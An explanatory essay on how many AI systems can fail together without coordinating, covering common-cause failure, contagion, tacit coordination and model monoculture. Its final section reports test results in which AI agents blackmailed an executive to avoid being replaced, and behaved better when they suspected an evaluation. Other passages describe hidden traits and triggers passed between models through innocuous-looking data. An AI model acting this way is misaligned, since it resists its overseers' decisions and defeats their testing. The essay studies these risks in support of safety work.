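# Correlated failure without coordination as a route to AI catastrophe

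## What correlated failure is, and how it differs from coordination

A *correlated failure* occurs when several systems fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict. Nuclear engineers have worried about this since the 1970s. A plant has duplicate pumps and generators so that one can break without harm, but a single bad maintenance procedure can disable all of them. The same worry applies to AI because developers train a model once and run it in thousands of places. Each copy has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), and so the same flaws. Some writers think such a failure, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls "correlated automation failure", could grow into a catastrophe. Others fear that AI systems could act together against the people who run them. The two can look much alike from outside. The term "correlated failure"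 covers both, since it refers only to systems failing together, whatever the reason.

### One event with four explanations

Suppose a thousand hospitals each order their supplies through a copy of the same AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text. One day, all the copies stop ordering the same drug. This could have happened in at least four ways.

A bad overnight update from the vendor could have caused this failure by changing how the agent reads package codes, so that every copy counted one box of the drug as a hundred and found the shelves full. In a *common-cause failure* like this, something the systems share produces the correlated failure, and no system acts because of what another does or what it expects another to do. The copies don't need to communicate, know about one another or share a goal.

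One copy might instead cancel an order by mistake, and the cancellation appears in a supplier database that the other copies consult. The next copy treats it as a sign that the maker has recalled the drug and cancels too, so a third copy finds two cancellations. This is *contagion*, in which one system's failure makes others fail by changing their inputs or conditions. Contagion needs a channel, but almost anything can be one, such as a price, a stock level or a shared file, and no copy needs any information about the others as agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise separates the spread of an error or a malicious instruction through a system's links from miscoordination, its term for misread messages and botched handoffs between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

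Now suppose that the supplier would cut its price if all the hospitals held back at once, but a hospital that held back alone would run short. The copies send no messages, but each predicts that the others will hold back on the day the supply contract comes up for renewal, because that is the obvious day, so it does too. This is *tacit coordination*, in which each system acts as it does because it expects the others to do the same, without any messages between them. Here "expects" means that the system's choice depends on a prediction of the others' choices and would change if the prediction changed, without implying that the system has an inner life.

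The agents could also arrange the same boycott openly by proposing and confirming a date on a shared message board. *Coordination*, open or tacit, means that systems fit their actions to one another, through messages or expectations, so that the actions work together.

| Explanation | Channel between the systems | Model of the other systems | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause failure: a bad update | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
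| Contagion: one cancellation misleads the next copy | Needed, of any sort | Not needed | Not needed |
| Tacit coordination: each copy stops because it expects the rest to stop | Not needed | Needed | Not strictly, but each must gain by matching |
| Open coordination: the copies agree by message | Needed, and it must carry messages | Needed | Usually, though a bargain will do |

Players whose interests partly conflict can still coordinate tacitly if they also have an interest in common. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game, given to language models, that illustrates this. Two players divide a set of disks without communicating, each assigning every disk either to itself or to the other player. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets the disk's value; if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The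 players have opposed interests in who gets each disk, but a common interest in avoiding disagreement.

Real events can mix these explanations. A bad update might reach only fifty copies, whose cancellations then mislead the other nine hundred and fifty. Definitions of "collusion" also vary. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reserves the word for agents that actively communicate, explicitly or implicitly, and classes everything short of that as coordination or cooperation. An earlier definition, from Foxabbott and colleagues, depends on whether the agents benefit jointly at a victim's expense. That is hard to apply when nobody can say what an agent gained, as in the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

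### Reichenbach's test for a common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the idea of a common cause a precise form in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out as follows. Take two events, A and B, that occur together more often than chance would have it, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). If neither causes the other, then some earlier event C causes both, and C satisfies these conditions (the upright bar means "given that"):

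P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C), and P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations express the main idea, that once we know whether C happened, learning that A happened gives us no further information about B. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" A from B. The inequalities mean that C makes each event more likely, and the four conditions together entail the correlation that needed explaining.

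In the hospital example, let A be the failure of the copy at one hospital and B the failure of the copy at another, both on a given day, and let C be a bad update. Say that C has a probability of 0.01, that each copy fails with probability 0.9 if C occurs (a few servers miss the update), and that each fails with probability 0.001 if it does not. The chance that any one copy fails is then

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999, or about 1 in 100.

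If the copies failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.00999 × 0.00999, which is about 0.0001. But the actual figure is

0.01 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.99 × (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.0081.

Both copies failing together is about 81 times more likely than if their failures were independent, though neither copy affects the other. A thousand copies would have an average of about ten failures a day in either case. Independent copies would produce roughly ten every day, while copies that share an update produce about one failure on 99 days out of 100 and about 900 on the remaining day.

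A correlation over many days supports the existence of a common cause but does not show that the cause was at work on a particular day. Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady often fall ill together because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is bad one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, against 2.9% if the illnesses were independent. Yet on a night when both are ill, the chance that the food was bad is only about 88%. When two hospital copies fail, the same calculation gives a chance of more than 99.9% that they share a cause, because failures from other causes are so rare in that example.

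Contagion should fail the test. Even on a day with no bad update, one copy's cancellation raises the chance of the next, so the failures stay correlated after accounting for the update. But failures can also stay correlated without contagion. If the copies have two common causes, a bad update and a misleading supplier notice, accounting for the update alone will leave their failures correlated, and an investigator could mistake the remaining correlation for contagion.

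Tacit coordination is harder to classify because it can pass the test. The copies share a way of reasoning and a conspicuous date, and given those two facts, each copy's decision may be statistically independent of the others. Given an open agreement, the separate acts that carry it out can also be independent of one another. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the systems did not influence one another after C. Whether each system took the others into account depends on what C was and how it affected them.

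### What a shared cause does and does not require

Engineers have argued for decades about how to define common-cause failure. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that no standard definition exists. The most useful refinements for AI come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), such a failure requires both a shared cause and a "coupling factor", the condition that exposes several components to that cause, such as a common design or maintenance crew.

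The failures can have different mechanisms. The NRC gives the case of two motor-operated valves in a plant with poor control of its procedures. One valve fails because somebody set a limit switch wrongly. Finding the other valve's switch set correctly does not show that the valve will work, since the same poor control could have led somebody to install its packing wrongly. The failures can also happen at different times. Risk analysts generally ask whether they fall within the period for which the plant needs the equipment, often 24 hours. The equivalent for the hospitals is the number of days that the drug on the shelves will last. If a bad update makes one copy misread its stock on Monday and another misread a price on Wednesday, the update is still a common cause, and if the shelves hold a week's supply, both failures fall within the relevant period.

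The NRC's usage is wider than the definition above in one respect, because its list of possible shared causes includes an unintended cascade from another failure in the plant. Such a cascade is contagion, which is better kept separate for AI systems.

### Homogeneity and monoculture

The coupling factor among AI systems is usually some similarity between them. *Homogeneity* is similarity among deployed AI systems in a stated respect, such as weights, training method, training data or goals. The respect has to be stated because two agents may have identical weights but different instructions, or come from rival companies but share much of their training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce, so company names are a poor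 guide to how similar systems are.

*Monoculture* means that many users or institutions depend on the same or closely similar models. A thousand identical agents in a test laboratory are homogeneous, but they become a monoculture only when institutions such as hospitals rely on them. The economic theory goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, when everybody adopts the scoring rule that looks best to each decision-maker, society can end up worse off than it would with noisy, independent judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that applications in healthcare, finance and education now depend on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can appear in all the applications built on it.

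*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two failures that are easy to confuse. "Monoculture collapse" comes from how an organisation has specified its system. In the paper's example, five fraud-detection agents adapted from one base model all miss the same new scheme because the base model misreads a certain turn of phrase, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree. "Conformity bias" arises during interaction, as when one agent on a planning panel argues for a social-media campaign and the others go along with it. The fraud case is a common-cause failure and the panel case is close to contagion, but a reader who saw only the final unanimous answer could not tell them apart.

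Similarity alone does not make agents' decisions correlated. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers many agents that must each decide whether to use a resource with limited capacity. If every agent follows the same rule, "use it with probability p", and draws its own random number, their decisions are uncorrelated even though the agents are identical. Correlation arises when similar agents reason deterministically from the same recent history, because they then reach the same conclusion at the same moment. Likewise, a shared flaw leads to correlated failure only if something triggers it in many copies within the same period.

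### Alike by habit, and alike because it pays

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish systems that merely act alike from systems that match one another on purpose. The researchers gave 16 language models and 301 people twelve open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, some were offered a reward for matching an unseen partner, and some were offered a reward for differing from one. The researchers measured how likely two independent subjects of the same type were to give the same answer.

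With no reason to match, two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, compared with 14% for two people. The researchers call this *primary* monoculture. The copies agree because they are alike, which is the basis of common-cause failure. When matching was rewarded, agreement rose to 72% for models and 31% for people. The increase is *strategic* monoculture, and it amounts to tacit coordination, since the copies had no way to communicate. The number 1 made up under 6% of the models' answers when any number would do and nearly 79% when they had to match. Agreement between different models also rose, from 37% to 53%.

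In one odd case not visible in the averages, copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 92% of the time with no incentive, 92% with an incentive to match and 93% with an incentive to differ. Their agreement was very high but showed no sign of coordination. Across all the models, copies with an incentive to differ still gave the same answer 27% of the time, against 4% for people. If a shortage made it sensible for the hospital agents to spread their orders over several suppliers, many of them might well choose the same one and appear to have coordinated.

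There are also reasons for caution about the strategic part. When Ballestero and colleagues varied whether the instructions described the partner as an identical copy or as "another person", the models' written reasoning changed considerably, but their average success rates barely changed. Aharon and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer did not improve its tacit coordination. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. What a model writes about the other player is therefore weak evidence that it based its choice on a prediction about that player. The experiments were also parlour games with trivial stakes. They show that models can match without messages when the instructions ask for it, but they do not show that deployed agents would do so unasked.

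### Misaligned systems and faulty ones

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The word does not imply malice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe requires neither a conscious nor a hostile machine, and they cite earlier work on how the objectives a system learns may differ from the ones its designers intended. A merely faulty system has the right goal but fails to achieve it. Reid and colleagues focused on such faults because they judged, in mid-2025, that most risks to organisations came from unreliable models and few from deceptive ones.

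A common-cause failure can involve faulty or misaligned systems. The hospital agents with the bad package codes are faulty: they are trying to keep the shelves stocked but have miscounted. Suppose instead that training rewarded the agents for low spending, and they learned to pursue that. For two years nobody notices, because the cheapest orders also keep the shelves stocked. Then the price of one drug triples, and all thousand copies stop ordering it. These agents are misaligned, but this is still a common-cause failure, because each copy responds only to the price and would have done the same if no other copies existed.

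Coordination does not imply misalignment either. Agents may be doing exactly what their users want when they agree by message to stop buying a scarce drug so that a hospital with an emergency can have it. The case people fear is *simultaneous defection*, in which many misaligned systems turn against human control at the same time. Even then, a shared trigger could explain the timing, without any system taking account of the others.

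### Why the difference matters

The arguments for the two dangers rest on different premises. An argument that a common-cause failure could be catastrophic has to show that many systems share a defect, that something will trigger it widely, and that people could not repair the damage in time, but it needs no claim about the systems' aims. An argument from coordination must add that the systems can message or predict one another, that they stand to gain from acting jointly, and that they can settle on a moment to act. Evidence that systems are alike gives some support to these added premises, since in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of models that agreed more without an incentive also tended to agree more when they were rewarded for matching. The claim that the systems stand to gain from acting jointly still needs a separate argument.

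Each cause also leaves different evidence. After a bad update, most of the failing copies should share a version number that the working copies lack. Contagion produces a sequence of failures that follows the links between systems. An open agreement leaves messages, if they were saved. Tacit coordination leaves the least evidence, and an investigator may have to rerun the agents with different information about one another to detect it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes telling coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI, because shared training data or similar design can produce false signs of collusion, and there may be no equivalent of a cartel's meeting minutes to show which occurred.

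Different mechanisms call for different safeguards. Releasing an update to twenty hospitals before the other nine hundred and eighty limits a common-cause failure, and so does running more than one model, provided that the models don't share the relevant flaw. Restricting what the agents can read from one another slows contagion and hinders open agreement. It doesn't prevent a common-cause failure, because the bad update would still reach all thousand copies even if the hospital network blocked every message between its agents.

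## What makes many AI systems fail alike, and how the likeness is measured

The thousand hospital agents have the same weights and vendor, and they receive the same faulty update. Most AI systems in use have less in common. How often two systems fail together depends on what they share, which can range from identical weights to only being exposed to the same event.

### Weights, base models and data

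Given the same input, two copies of a model with identical weights compute the same probabilities for the next word. Their answers may still differ, because most deployments choose each word partly at random and each copy works with its own customer's data. But any error in the weights is present in every copy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market in which each firm has a language model rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If every firm uses one model that ranks consistently, they all interview the same people, and three-quarters of the applicants get no interviews, however many firms are hiring. If 20 firms each ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expects that advanced systems will often share the same weights, since training a model costs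 far more than running another copy of it.

Two products can also share a *base model*, the result of a long first round of training on text. Developers train the base model a little further for each product, a step known as *fine-tuning*, and the products keep most of what it learned, including its mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked at exam-style questions that two models both got wrong. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which handles images, and its text-only Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect if Meta built the first on the second. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet these two matched 99.87% of the time, so a customer using one to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

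Models built on different base models may still have learned from the same text. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs contained a vulnerability, and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem attributes these errors to insecure code in the training data. Changing vendors usually doesn't remove this link between models, because vendors train on overlapping public sources. The overlap also lets an attacker who can tamper with a popular source compromise many models at once.

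### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers also train models on the output of other models, a practice called *distillation*. A "student" model learns to reproduce what a "teacher" model writes, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which the student picks up a trait of the teacher that appears nowhere in the text it trains on.

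*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet in many of these experiments it names the cat as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

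In the original work, transfer depended heavily on the models sharing a base. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's Qwen. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical explanation. If fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights in some direction, and the student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher, then training the student to match the teacher's output on any subject tends to move its weights in the same direction. A student trained on the teacher's numbers can therefore also pick up its love of cats.

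Later studies disagree about how closely related the teacher and student must be for the effect to occur. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers and found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another family. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was far weaker. A student passed their test if it ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every student in a comparison group. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students passed, and their probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 percentage points.

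The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights of their small model, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on LoRA.

Models can also pass on worse traits than a taste for cats. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the record of the board, and had it generate number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the same model without the extra training. However, the students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words at each point, which a company training on a rival's published text would not have. If the effect holds up outside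 the laboratory, bad behavior could spread from one model to related models through data that any human reviewer would consider harmless.

### Methods, prompts, tools and triggers

Most AI developers reward their models for answers that people rate as helpful, so rival models may learn the same habits even from different data. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all overestimated how often the answer to a forecasting question would be yes. It lists training on human feedback as one possible cause, along with shared data and similar architecture, but does not separate the three. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that the trend is stronger among models trained to follow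 instructions.

A shared prompt can matter as much as shared weights. Many products put a standing instruction, the *system prompt*, before everything the user types, and a vendor can change it for all its customers at once. Nief and colleagues showed that a model's behavior may depend heavily on one line of this prompt. In one test, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on number lists from a teacher model that had a preference for wolves. The fine-tuned model named the wolf in 50% of its replies when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it, not far above the original model's 9%. A vendor could therefore switch on a hidden behavior in every copy by editing a seemingly unrelated sentence. Prompts can also make models that have little else in common fail together. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) gave a mixed group of models severely conflicting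 instructions, and their joint failures rose 4.3-fold.

Shared tools, such as a common database or search engine, can feed the same bad information to every system that uses them. A second working paper, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), simulates this by having eight deployed models repair corrupted records. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version of a record. In the other, each received a version drawn independently from the same pool. The average failure rate was almost the same, at 59.2% with independent versions and 59.9% with a shared one, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. An operator who watched only the average would have missed this increase. The result is tentative because the paper has not been peer reviewed and the study did not meet all of its own criteria for success.

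Finally, an event such as a price rise or a news story can reach many systems at once and trigger a flaw that had been dormant in all of them. Dubiński and colleagues built a small example of such a flaw. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on number sequences the teacher had generated. The student answered in French to 23.5% of the prompts with a woman's name and to none of those with a man's. Testing the student only with men's names would not have revealed the flaw, even if a thousand copies had been tested.

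### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Knowing how two systems are related is not enough to predict how often they will fail together. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them are wrong falls very fast as the number of versions grows.

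John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts how 27 students at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

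A theoretical result by Eckhardt and Lee explains how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ be the chance that a version fails on a given input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies from input to input. On any one input, two programmers err independently, and both versions fail with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(one given version fails) = mean of θ

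P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence would give only the first term, (mean of θ)². The variance is the resulting error, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that θ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%. The mean is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

so a single version fails about 6% of the time. Independence would put the chance of a double failure at 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.0035. The actual figure is

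0.9 × (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0251,

which is about seven times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs. This is Reichenbach's pattern again, with the difficulty of the input as the common cause.

The gap widens with more versions. The chance that all n versions fail is the mean of θⁿ.

| Versions | All fail, if independent | All fail, with θ as above | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
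| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.025 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0125 | 61 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2 trillion | about 1 in 10,000 | about 190 million |

Ten versions are still much safer than one, but multiplying their separate failure rates would make the chance that all ten fail together seem nearly 200 million times smaller than it is.

Ghanem applies the same reasoning to two systems of different kinds, such as a model that writes code and a model that checks it. Each has its own θ, and the covariance of the two replaces the variance. It measures how far the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. If the covariance is negative, the two fail together less often than independent systems would. For instance, if the second program in the example above finds a different 10% of inputs hard, both fail on the same input with a probability of about 0.0011, less than a third of the independent figure.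 To check a real pair, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on flaws in the writer's output by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio above 1 means that the checker shares some of the writer's blind spots.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, they kept the 48 programs that passed 200 preliminary tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on a million random inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The excess was far greater within a single language, with two or more of the 13 Pascal programs failing together on 419 inputs instead of the expected three.

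Most of the overlap came from one error in geometry. Parts of the specification ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for example when the points lie almost in a line. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages. When two programs in different languages both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs more than half the time. The choice of agent did matter, since no Codex (OpenAI) program that passed the preliminary tests failed afterwards, but mixing agents and languages did not remove the shared error.

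Voting reduced failures, but by less than the averages suggest. Ron and colleagues tried every possible team of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs on its team can outvote it. The worst team still failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. The experiment covers only one well-known specification, and other tasks may produce more or fewer shared mistakes.

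### How often language models are wrong together

Overall agreement between language models is a misleading measure of how alike they fail, because good models agree mostly by being right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Helm, which is run at Stanford and covered 71 models, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which covered 349 models, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

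Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures, which weakens the safety case for running the best model from each of several vendors. The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem, though, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Two models can both choose a wrong answer because it looks more plausible than the other wrong options, as two students might.

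Kim and colleagues also ran their job market with each firm using a randomly chosen model. Even with 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% under random ranking. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure shared errors alone.

Goel and colleagues devised a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is. It is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

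CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what this probability would be for two models that were as accurate as these but whose errors were unrelated. If chance agreement is 50% and observed agreement is 75%, CAPA is 0.5, because 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with the accuracy of the group.

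This likeness matters for human correction because people increasingly use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and a clear link remained after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues describe the likely mechanism, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

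Multiple-choice tests are far from most real decisions, and forecasting is a little closer. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were known by the time of the test. He measured error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. Some of the answers might have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation hardly changed when Spiro excluded 154 suspicious questions.

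These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared bias than they appear. Every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome, so errors can be correlated without any shared bias. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but he takes that range from other research, so the comparison is loose. The shared lean towards yes is better evidence of a common bias, because ignorance alone would not make all three models lean the same way.

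If company names are a poor guide to how alike two models are, a buyer needs a better one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tests a method that needs only samples of the models' writing. Tieman and Markou collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. Two texts that compress well together have many patterns in common. After correcting for how often each character occurs, they used what remained to measure how differently two models produce text. They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

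Pairs whose writing differed more in this sense made fewer of the same mistakes. The rank correlation was -0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten tests. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most alike pairs to 0.086 among the least alike. It barely differed when pairs were ranked by similarity of meaning, at about 0.14 at both ends of the scale. The method could help someone choose among models, but it would not make their errors independent, since even the least alike pairs shared more wrong answers than the chance baseline predicted.

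### How much of the likeness is difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee's formula suggests a deflating explanation for all these numbers. Perhaps the models have no common defect, and some questions are just hard for everybody. Zinner's first working paper, which is not peer reviewed, tests this on a collection of 27,842 questions. Among the pairs of models with enough questions in common, the median CAPA was 0.498, which looks like a great deal of shared failure. Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which

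P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

Here s is the skill of the language model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the formula gives each language model an expected result on each question. Zinner asked whether two models still tended to do worse than expected on the same questions. They did not. The median correlation between two models' deviations from their expected results was -0.018, which is practically zero.

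Goel and colleagues report that difficulty is not a significant confounder, which appears to contradict Zinner, but they could both be right because they asked different questions. Goel and colleagues asked why similarity rises with capability, and found that harder questions had only slightly higher similarity. Zinner asked how much of the overall level of shared failure would remain once difficulty was taken out. The compression study does not contradict Zinner either. Its baseline allows for tempting wrong answers but uses each model's overall error rate, so failures that coincide because a question is hard still count as more than chance.

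Zinner's result does show that a high rate of shared errors is not by itself evidence of a hidden flaw common to the models, so the 60% figure from Kim and colleagues does not prove that such a flaw exists.

The finding does not show that the failures are independent in the sense that matters to someone relying on the systems. If a hospital's two agents both fail on hard cases, it has no working agent for those cases, whatever the reason. Difficulty is a common cause of failure, and it is the only one in the table of ten versions above. The finding does affect the remedy, because replacing one model with another will not help much if the same cases are hard for both. Sending those cases to a person or a different kind of tool might help.

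Another problem is that Zinner's method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own results. Suppose every model has learned the same wrong dose for a drug from a popular website. They will all get a question about that dose wrong, and the fitted formula will rate it as very hard, though any pharmacist would find it easy. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove the kind of shared flaw that the adjustment was supposed to leave in. Testing people on the same questions would help to separate shared flaws from real difficulty, because a question that models get wrong but people get right points to something in the models.

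A median can also hide closely related pairs like the two Llama models, and this median was measured on ordinary test questions, with no faulty update or poisoned database. Zinner makes a similar point and treats common shocks as a separate channel. When ten models answered 1,500 new questions, a small positive link remained between models from different families after the adjustment. The groups of models that failed together did not correspond to developers, scoring 0.012 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match.

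### From wrong answers to misconduct

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mistakes rather than the misconduct described in takeover stories, and models that get the same geometry problem wrong don't necessarily share a willingness to deceive or sabotage. The best-known evidence on shared misconduct comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests that the AI developer Anthropic published in 2025. Models from several developers acted as agents inside a fictional company. In one scenario, iAfrica reported, the agent discovered that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace the agent with another AI system. The agent could try to prevent its replacement through blackmail.

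Most of the models did so most of the time. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. thezvi's blog post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a remark, apparently from one of the researchers, that prompts tuned on an older Claude model worked unchanged on models from four other developers.

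Each model faced the scenario alone, so the tests give no evidence of coordination. They do suggest that θ for misconduct is close to zero in ordinary work and very high in one rare situation. Suppose this situation makes up one task in 10,000, and each of two systems misbehaves in 80% of such tasks and never otherwise. Each then misbehaves in 0.008% of all tasks, a rate that would look reassuring in any routine audit. But if both face the same situation and one misbehaves, the chance that the other does too is 80%. That is enough for large-scale common-cause misconduct, provided that many systems face the situation at about the same time.

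It is doubtful that it would, because the researchers designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour. The models also did not all behave alike. Anthropic left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they misread the prompts, and in an adjusted version o3 blackmailed only 9% of the time, according to iAfrica. In the remark quoted by thezvi, Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Models that share a suspicion of being tested could therefore all look safe in an evaluation but misbehave outside it.

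The behaviour has also proved easier to change than the 2025 figures might suggest. Anthropic's May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that after changes to safety training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, with no blackmail. Likeness can therefore help a developer, because a successful change to a training method can benefit every later model trained with it. But the result covers one developer's models on one well-known test. In a later discussion of its own audits, Anthropic concedes that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and that transcripts with no mention of being tested are far from enough to rule this out.

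Misconduct has also occurred outside fictional companies. In 2026 Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models had taken harmful actions. It found that each incident involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic considers such harmful actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its account explains the incidents entirely by the models and the tasks they were given.

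## How to tell whether systems that misbehaved together had coordinated

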